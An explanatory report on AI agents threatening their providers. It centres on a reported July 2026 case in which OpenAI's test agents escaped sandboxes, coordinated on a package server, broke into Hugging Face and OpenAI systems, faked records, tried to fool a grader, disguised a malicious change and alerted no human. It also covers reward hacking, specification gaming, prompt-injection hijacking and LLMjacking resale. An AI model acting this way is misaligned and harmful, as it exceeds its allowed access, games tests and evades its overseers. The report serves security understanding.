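# Could AI agents be turned against the AI providers they depend on?

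## What are AI agents, and how do they depend on AI providers?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as running code or calling web services. It works towards a goal in steps, using the result of each action to choose the next, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines such a system as one or more generative AI models plus the surrounding software, or "scaffolding", that gives the models their tools. This definition comes from NIST's 2026 call for public comment, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*.

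An agent's model usually runs on the computers of a model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that sells access to AI models. The agent reaches those computers over the internet. The provider in turn depends on AI infrastructure, including chips, data centres and the sites that distribute software. While working, an agent therefore has a live connection to its suppliers, an account that they accept, and often permission to run commands. Security agencies, researchers and providers have begun to ask whether that connection could be used to harm the suppliers.

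### One coding task, from request to result

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A developer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

The Codex program on the developer's laptop puts the developer's sentence at the end of a longer prompt. The prompt starts with general instructions and a list of tools, including a shell for running commands and a web search. It then gives the rules on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and names the current folder. The program sends the whole prompt to OpenAI, where a trained model is run to produce an answer, a step called inference.

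Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and providers bill by the token. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters of English per token, so the developer's request is roughly eleven tokens. Providers can charge different prices for input and output tokens. Reasoning tokens, which a model uses for work the user never sees, count as output.

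The model first returns a tool call, a structured request for the laptop to display the README. The Codex program runs that command, adds the file's contents to the prompt and sends everything to OpenAI again. In further rounds, the agent might read the source code, write the diagram and check the file. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the developer instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

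Because every call includes the conversation so far, the total number of input tokens grows much faster than the number of steps. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each round adds *k* more, an agent sends *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens over *n* calls. In a hypothetical but plausible case, the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000. After 31 rounds, the last prompt is 65,000 tokens long, but the agent has sent about 1.1 million in total. Doubling the number of rounds would raise that total to about 4.1 million.

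Two techniques limit the effects of this growth. Codex condenses the history once it passes a set length. Providers also use prompt caching, which reuses earlier computation when a new prompt begins exactly as the last one did. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, but *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that it doesn't reduce the number of tokens. Caching also fails easily. An early version of Codex caused cache misses by listing some of its tools in an inconsistent order.

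In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 real software problems and ran each model four times on every problem. An agentic coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. When the same model repeated the same problem, its most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and the largest gap was thirtyfold. The expensive runs were not reliably more accurate, and they tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly. The models also predicted their own token use poorly and consistently underestimated it. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports separate experiments in which input tokens also dominated and token use also varied between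 runs.

Bai and colleagues tested models from 2025, so the exact multiples will become outdated. The mechanism behind them has not changed, and it matters to providers because they can predict very little from a one-line request about the load that will follow it.

### The layers beneath the agent

The application, here the Codex program, is the layer the developer sees. It holds the loop, the tools and the permissions. The model only produces text, which the application then acts on. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that if someone alters a tool call between the model and the application, the agent executes the altered version, and a coding agent does so with the developer's authority over the machine.

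Many agents reach providers through a gateway, a service that puts several providers behind one address. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, the gateway checks who is calling, picks a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the answer and records the tokens. Developers like gateways because they can switch providers by changing one setting, but this means a single intermediary holds credentials for many accounts and can read or change what passes through. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 such services, in which 9 (about 2%) inserted malicious tool calls into answers and 18 (about 4%) abused credentials in transit. Developers have no easy way to tell which gateways do this.

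The request to the model provider needs an API key, a secret string that lets a program use the service and identifies the account to charge. Anyone who has the key can spend on that account. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* warns that a compromised key can lead to unexpected charges, use up the owner's monthly quota and interrupt their access.

The provider also applies a rate limit, a cap on how much one account may use a service in a given time. OpenAI limits both requests and tokens per minute. Its caps apply to a whole organisation or project, so one busy agent can use up the allowance its owner shares with colleagues. The sample limit in OpenAI's documentation is 150,000 tokens a minute, enough for two of the 65,000-token calls in the calculation above but not a third. OpenAI also limits sudden growth in traffic, with a rule of thumb that above a million input tokens a minute,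 traffic should rise by no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

OpenAI says it sets these caps to prevent abuse such as deliberate flooding, to share capacity fairly and to manage the total load. A cap limits an account whatever the cause of its traffic, so it stops runaway and malicious agents but also restricts paying customers with large jobs. Many accounts, each within its own limit, can still add up to more traffic than the provider can serve.

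That ceiling is set in the cloud's data centres, where chips carry out the inference. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the launch of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as an example of a service reaching its ceiling. Users arrived in huge numbers, the company had underestimated how much computing the model's long reasoning would need, and the service was disrupted without any attack. Agents can also depend on the cloud for a place to act. For instance, OpenAI's test agents run their commands in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

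The agent uses the last layer if the diagram needs a drawing library that the laptop lacks. It can install one by downloading a package, a ready-made piece of software, from a public registry. Many companies route such downloads through their own package server. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI described this kind of server as "a proxy and cache for package registries". A model hub such as Hugging Face is a similar source for models and datasets. Developers can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters its maker has published, without any provider, but they still have to download it from somewhere.

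Providers depend on open-source software too. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) notes that a flaw in open-source software used by ChatGPT leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details.

### How an agent comes to act against a supplier

An attacker can hijack someone else's agent so that it follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. This often happens because the agent reads those instructions in an email or a web page and treats them as part of its task. The hijacked agent keeps its owner's key and permissions, so its actions look legitimate. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber agencies in five countries, warns that audit logs then appear normal, which delays detection. NIST researchers have demonstrated hijacking in tests. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in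 which hijacked agents did an attacker's computing while appearing to work normally, and others in which groups of agents wasted resources on one another's messages.

An attacker can also run agents directly, without deception, through a purchased account or stolen access. Using stolen access this way is called LLMjacking. The attacker is then limited mainly by the agents' skill. ExploitGym tests this skill by requiring an agent to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Before July 2026, OpenAI's models had produced at least one correct answer on 700 of its 898 tasks.

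Even without an attacker, an agent may pursue its task by harmful means that nobody asked for. This is called specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) recounts an everyday case, reported in the Australian press in August 2026, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. In the most serious known case, in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests overloaded a package server and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI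 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Finally, a plain fault can make an agent send excessive traffic. OpenAI warns developers about nested retry loops. If two layers of software each make three attempts, a request that keeps failing is sent nine times. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a larger hypothetical case, in which a small flaw leads a group of agents to replan and hand tasks back and forth until the system strains. A fault differs from unprompted harm in its purpose, since the excess traffic does nothing for the task, whereas the gym assistant's tampering got its user the class.

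The distinctions matter because a remedy for one cause can miss another. Checks on new customers may catch an attacker who buys access, but not one who later hijacks an honest customer's agent. Guarding API keys doesn't stop an agent from misusing a key it properly holds. NIST makes some of the same distinctions in a notice that separates attacks on a model from harm by "uncompromised models", though the notice leaves out the deliberate use of agents for cyberattacks. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to that notice that basic security principles still hold but need adapting to agents.

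### What harm an agent could do

Security specialists sort threats by whether they affect availability, confidentiality or integrity, and Moia and colleagues apply that scheme to systems built on language models. The harms to an AI supplier closely match these three categories. Overload makes a service slow or unavailable by using up its capacity, and is called a denial-of-service attack when deliberate. Intrusion means gaining access to systems, data or credentials without the supplier's permission. Manipulation means altering what the supplier builds or delivers, such as a model, a dataset, a package or an answer.

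The table shows the causes against the harms. Each mark is a minimum based on the works named above, and further cases could raise it.

| How the agent comes to do harm | Overload | Intrusion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker hijacks someone else's agent | Shown in research | Shown in research | Only proposed |
| An attacker runs agents on bought or stolen access | Shown in research | Shown in research | Only proposed |
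| The agent uses harmful means unprompted | Seen in practice | Seen in practice | Seen in practice |
| A fault makes the agent send excessive traffic | Shown in research | Only proposed | Only proposed |

The marks for research are based on experiments on test systems. None of those experiments took down or broke into a working AI provider. The overload mark for attackers who run their own agents is based on laboratory inputs that make a model generate far more text than a task needs. The overload mark for faults is based on tests in which agents started background processes with no clear end.

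The entries for practice are also uneven. The evidence for overload and intrusion comes from the events of July 2026. The evidence for unprompted manipulation is milder. OpenAI found that agents cheated on their tasks during a training run and that the training then reinforced the cheating, so the agents' behavior changed the model OpenAI was building. The only support for a fault leading to intrusion or manipulation is a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, in which agents already degraded by excess traffic pick up a malicious tool.

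## What happened when OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI and Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes, took over a package server in OpenAI's research network and broke into Hugging Face, the model hub. Six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill, and no outsider steered them. Most of the tasks they discussed with one another had never been solved by any model.

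OpenAI's technical report, published in late August 2026, has the fullest chronology. Hugging Face's logs and a short outside investigation support parts of it. OpenAI is the only source for most events inside its own network.

OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. The agents got extra software through Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. They escaped mainly by exploiting flaws in this server, which could reach the internet.

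### First signs in training

The earliest known file left by agents on the server dates from 20 April. The behaviour became clearer on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying, and accidentally left a file on the package server during a failed attempt to get out through it.

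Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a file on purpose, asking any other agent with the data to upload it. Other agents found such notes on 13 May and added their own. The agents were now using the server as a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had planned. They didn't need to hack the server at this stage, because OpenAI had given them a shared login.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board. On the same day, agents on an unrelated research job used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. Around this time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission, but agents were still exchanging messages through the package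 server a month later.

### The package server's compromise and outage

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test obtained administrator credentials for the package server. Over the following week, they ran their own commands on it and shared the results on the board.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run. They also saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One possible explanation is that network scanning looks much like normal activity in a hacking test.

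The run continued, and late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic made the server unavailable. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this was deliberate. The outage led responders to discover the intrusion on 5 July, when they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then built a clean replacement, removed the shared login from new jobs and reported the flaw to JFrog.

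The leaders of the incident response did not yet understand the message board or its importance. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the replacement server came online.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The new round of tests involved at least tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

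OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas in a message on the replacement server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. They soon divided up the work. One agent with a large remaining budget sent hundreds of assignments to others, and agents invented mailboxes, holds and vetoes to avoid disrupting one another's work.

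On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal some of their credentials. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. At 16:07 UTC on 11 July, an agent ran a command on one of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process datasets for the site. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling a single worker to having administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of computers managed as one system.

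The agents took production credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the proposal was closed without being merged, so it never reached a release. Agents also used an exposed account at an unnamed storage service and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

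At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some external process probably shut them down, because the agents had not been discussing when their budgets would run out. OpenAI had not yet connected its tests with Hugging Face, so it did not stop them in response to the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

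Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It then ran AI agents over the attackers' log to reconstruct what had happened, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company published its findings on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the case as apparently one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises.

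| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the tests that began on 7 July | At least tens of thousands | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents on the main message board, 8–13 July | About 1,200 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Messages and files they sent | More than 70,000 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Attackers' actions recovered by Hugging Face, 9–13 July | About 17,600 | noze |
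| Hugging Face workers on which agents ran code | 41 | OpenAI |

Few of the agents found one another. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of them used the board. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% took part.

### Access to OpenAI's research cluster

The agents had also regained administrator control of OpenAI's package server on 13 July. OpenAI did not yet know this on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

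On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving the package server's accounts. In a separate test, agents running on a different internal model had found keys that earlier agents had left on the server. They used the keys to regain administrator access, and the intrusion spread to a cloud cluster in the research network. Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also opened connections that may have exposed a small part of the internal research systems to the internet.

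Most of this happened after the alert. Agents read the secrets more than two and a half hours later, and created a new administrator account two hours after that. At 17:34, an agent finally solved its assigned challenge using the intended kind of attack. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on the outside account. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. At the end of August, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed its development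 of frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI reports that the incident didn't affect customer data or the functioning or availability of its products. The server that failed on 4 July was internal, and customers could still use ChatGPT and the company's other services. Agents replaced a trusted software image in the package server's store with their own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it. The incident therefore shows that agents can break into a provider's research systems and overload one of them, but not that they can take down or alter the service that customers use.

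### Why the agents did it

Each ExploitGym task specifies the flaw that an agent must use. The 198 tasks that no model had answered correctly in OpenAI's tests made up 22% of the total, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to probe their sandboxes and eventually join the board.

The benchmark's creators think even more of the tasks are broken, estimating that 30–40% cannot be solved through the intended flaw. If so, at least 269 tasks could not be solved as designed, yet only 198 had gone without a correct answer. Models would have had to reach the answer to about 70 of those 269 tasks in some other way, so a high score on ExploitGym does not reliably measure the skill it was built to test.

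Within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how the test generated its hidden answers. They could have submitted those answers and received full marks, but they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would also read the record of each attempt and reject any answer not found in the intended way. OpenAI used no such scorer, according to Wijk and colleagues, but much of the agents' later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an effort to fool one.

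The two main accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think information about the scorer mattered more. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, and the motives overlap. The difference matters in practice because hiding the answers better would not have removed an agent's reason to look for the scorer.

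Training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI describes a task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. In another task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing increased over part of a training run for the main model. It has not published a comparison with a model trained without such rewards, so how much those rewards contributed remains uncertain.

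OpenAI had also trained that model to persist and to work with other agents. Some of the training happened while the first message board and the unauthorised route to the internet were available. In July, the agents created a new board, repeating something that had been possible during their training.

The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back, including one that declined to join the attack and another that vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset. None alerted a human, and a search of the records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

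The agents were originally instructed to use only the intended flaw. On the board, they also received requests and assignments from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. In that respect, the incident resembles hijacking, except that the messages came from agents in the same tests.

### What METR and Redwood Research examined

On 29 July, the three investigators agreed to answer seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the test. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because the first sets of data had gaps and OpenAI invited them back twice.

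OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the models' reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, most of which were fragments of files. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigation covered an agreed period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. It did not cover the May events in training or the compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. It also did not assess how well safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behaviour arose in training, or OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims.

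The compromise of OpenAI's own systems bears most directly on whether agents can harm their provider, but it therefore has little independent confirmation. The investigators did ask for and see the record of the first agent believed to have gained administrator access on 26 June. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but it was working for OpenAI and its lawyers. The evidence for the attack on Hugging Face is stronger, because Hugging Face kept its own logs and found traces of OpenAI's package server in them.

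The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise it. The same model had powered some of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose work it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

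Agents had also tampered with some of the records. At least 96, or about 7%, contained results they had faked while looking for ways to fool the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but they may have missed subtler ones. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding from people. In one of the clearer exceptions, an agent wrote an innocent-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

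To test whether their data was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They estimate from this that the agents in their records produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The figures for the board's size are therefore fairly reliable, but the findings about motives depend much more on the judgement of an unreliable model.

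### How far the case applies to deployed agents

The incident is most relevant to agents that AI companies run inside their own research networks, because customers' agents work under different conditions. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do without them. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products, and some had much larger reasoning budgets than customers can buy. In OpenAI's later tests, its production set-up made such break-ins far rarer.

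About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell. One of these agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Their actions show that a publicly sold model could take part once OpenAI had removed the usual controls. Their small share doesn't measure how readily the model behaves this way, because it also depends on how many of the agents in the tests ran on that model.

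Customers set some of those controls. A developer who builds an agent decides what it may do and when a person must approve an action. An agent with wide permissions and little review would run under conditions closer to those in July, although OpenAI's filters would still apply. An open-weight model that someone runs on their own computers has no provider's filters.

The collaboration depended on many agents being able to write to the same server. A single coding agent on a laptop has no other agents to share a server with, but a company that gives hundreds of agents a shared store might unknowingly let them collaborate this way. There is no public evidence yet of deployed agents organising an attack in this way.

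Other companies' models have shown a milder form of the same tendency. *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports by the AI safety nonprofit Transluce, includes an October 2026 case in which models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families tried to get around a website's registration requirement and bot checks during benchmark runs. The report did not establish that any of them succeeded.

### Agents on other websites

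In September, Transluce published evidence that agents had also tried to hack websites while doing ordinary research tasks. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, describe attempts in May and June on the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics service Data USA and an Australian government health site. They link the last two to a group of OpenAI agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, says that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. Transluce's incomplete records show no successful break-in, but Australia's prime minister said that agents had downloaded non-public health statistics, though no patient data. Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*,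 reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents' involvement and described the activity as part of an internal evaluation. A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, reported that agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, including a failed hacking attempt. The department said it saw no effect on its services. The researchers also found failed attempts on Canada's national archives but do not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. None of these targets supplies AI companies, but the cases weaken the argument that only a hacking test would lead agents to hack. They also suggest that the activity began earlier than OpenAI's chronology shows, since Transluce found agents working around access limits on 6 March, more than six weeks before the first file in that chronology.

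## Can outsiders take over agents or steal access to models?

No outsider steered OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but outsiders can take over other people's AI in two main ways. They can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, or steal the credentials that let a program use a model. Most evidence of hijacking comes from tests, whereas criminals already steal and resell model access on a large scale.

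### Why an agent can mistake text for instructions

A model receives one long sequence of tokens that includes both the developer's request and the contents of any file the agent has opened. Labels mark which parts came from the developer and which came from a tool. Training teaches the model to take these labels into account, but nothing forces it to. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) states that language models "cannot programmatically distinguish between data and instructions".

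Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A program that saves a customer's comment can send the comment to the database separately from the command to save it, so the database never treats the comment as a command. A language model has no separate channels for commands and data.

Developers want agents to follow some of the instructions they find in files, so telling an agent to ignore all of them would not solve the problem. Many software projects, for example, include a file of rules for coding agents. Bazinska and colleagues describe an attacker who alters such a file so that the agent adds a malicious package to the code it writes. The attacker's rule looks like the legitimate ones, and only the context shows that it doesn't belong. For this reason, the researchers call such weaknesses "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched".

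Their formal definition starts from the fact that a model keeps no memory between calls, so all its information about the task at step *t* is in the prompt for that step, *C*. Its output is *m*(*C*), where *m* is the model. An attacker who controls part of the prompt can poison it, producing *C*′. The attack exploits a weakness if *m*(*C*′) differs from *m*(*C*).

This definition is very broad, because harmless text can also change a model's answer, and answers often vary from run to run. Bazinska and colleagues therefore test models by running every attack several times and scoring each output from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches what the attacker wanted.

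### How well models resist

Bazinska and colleagues compared 34 models using ten scenarios they built, each recreating the moment when an agent's model encounters an attack. Some attacks come directly from a user, and others are hidden in material such as a web page, a document or a tool description. The attackers' aims include stealing data, misusing tools and making the service unavailable.

Each scenario has three versions, for a total of 30 tests. The first gives the model minimal security instructions. The second gives more detailed instructions and, where relevant, includes additional harmless material in the prompt. The third uses the minimal instructions but runs the same model a second time as a judge that looks for attacks. The attacks came from an online game in which people tried to defeat the models, and the benchmark is based on 194,331 unique attempts.

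Larger models were no more secure than smaller ones, but models resisted attacks better when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning uses extra tokens, so this protection adds to the customer's bill and the provider's load.

The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how likely it is that an attack on a deployed agent will succeed. People had tailored the attacks to the scenarios, and each test covers a single call to the model. In a complete agent, the surrounding software might block the harmful action. But an agent that works for hours reads far more material than a single test contains, which gives attackers more opportunities. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, and providers have since released newer ones.

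Even an attack that rarely works could matter if many agents read the text containing it. For example, if it works on one agent in a thousand and 100,000 agents read it, about 100 would follow the attacker's instructions, each with its owner's API key and permissions. There is no public evidence that anyone has used hijacked agents against an AI provider this way.

### Who pays for stolen access

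In LLMjacking, an attacker uses stolen credentials or an exposed system to run a model at someone else's expense, without needing to deceive an agent. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024.

Much of the recent evidence comes from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 2 November with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant had investigated several thefts of model access that year. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that the victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transport, and were based in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. The thefts involved several cloud and model providers.

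Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. The total at some organisations reached $1 million before access was cut off, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). These figures come from cases serious enough for Mandiant to investigate, so they do not show what a typical theft costs.

There is less evidence from other countries. Allan Juma, an engineer at the security company ESET, says the main targets in South Africa are large telecommunications companies and banks, but he describes the local data as limited (Tredger, 2026, *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*).

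The thieves most often got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials, including keys that developers had left in public code. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, adds that one group used a fake portal for AI users to trick people into handing over login tokens. In several cases, the thieves used the victim's cloud account to activate an AI service the victim had never switched on, so even a company that uses no AI can receive a large AI bill.

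Google compares LLMjacking with cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking usually drains resources gradually, whereas LLMjacking can run up very large charges within hours. A likely reason is that a stolen model key gives access to the provider's data centres, which have far more computing power than most victims own.

### How criminals pool and resell access

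The criminals increasingly specialise. Some break into companies and steal credentials. Others run illicit gateways, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", and sell subscribers access through many stolen keys. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, the operators use open-source gateway software and their own relay systems to pool the keys, measure each subscriber's use and hide where requests come from.

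One such service, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Tredger says a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google believes that Jet Night needs stolen keys to make a profit, but this is an inference from its business model and doesn't confirm where all its access comes from.

Google linked Jet Night to an actor that made more than 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) describes these calls as part of a case in which one victim incurred nearly $1 million in token costs. Covering that bill would take roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each. The service could not offer such use at that price if it had to pay the provider itself.

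The traffic averaged more than 17 calls a second. If these calls caused the whole bill, each cost about $2. That is a lot for a short question, so many of the calls probably carried long prompts, such as those agents send, or used expensive models. This estimate is rough because Sugue describes the calls and the bill separately, and the bill may include other use.

### What the thefts mean for providers

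A provider can mistake stolen access for sudden growth in a paying customer's business. Rate limits are less effective against a thief who can create more accounts. TechRadar describes an attacker who got around the limits by continually creating and deleting accounts inside a victim's cloud project.

The thefts show that criminals can obtain large amounts of computing from providers without paying, but not that anyone has used this access to overload a provider. The published accounts describe fraudulent bills, not outages, and Muncaster quotes Google's conclusion that the "ultimate objective" is to make money from the models and computing resources. Resellers need the provider to keep working, because an outage would leave them with nothing to sell. They also have a reason to keep traffic low enough that the provider doesn't investigate.

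That restraint depends on what the buyer wants. Someone could use resold access for another purpose, such as copying a model, which people also do through fraudulent accounts. The provider would have trouble identifying the buyer because the requests would come from the victim's account. Blocking that account would interrupt the victim's service, but the reseller could move its subscribers to another stolen key.

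### Agents that look for models to take over

Criminals have begun to automate the search for AI models they can access. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec described an AI agent that looks for models anyone can reach over the internet, then uses them to plan further attacks at the expense of the models' owners. Its targets include companies' own model servers, test systems and gateways, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026).

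Symantec found the agent through a honeypot, a decoy system that records what attackers do. The decoy posed as an unprotected AI service, and the attackers sent it the agent's full instructions, believing a real model would carry them out. The instructions told the agent to find new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

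At normal prices, a task of that length could be very expensive. An attacker with stolen access avoids that cost and has less to fear from a ban, because the provider would be banning someone else's account. An agent of this kind could keep gaining computing power, since the credentials it steals may give it access to more models.

The decoy shows what the attackers intended, but Symantec did not carry out the instructions, so the evidence does not show how many real systems the agent took over or whether a commercial model would have cooperated. The decoy also received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs that were looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings files.

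An earlier campaign had a similar supply chain. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or about 972 a day. Pillar Security traced them to an operation that found exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Techzine counts sessions and Symantec counts requests, so comparing their figures does not show whether such attacks increased during 2026.

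Government evidence also links resold model access to wider hacking. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which describes attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said these attacks cost little largely because of freely available hacking software, which attackers combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

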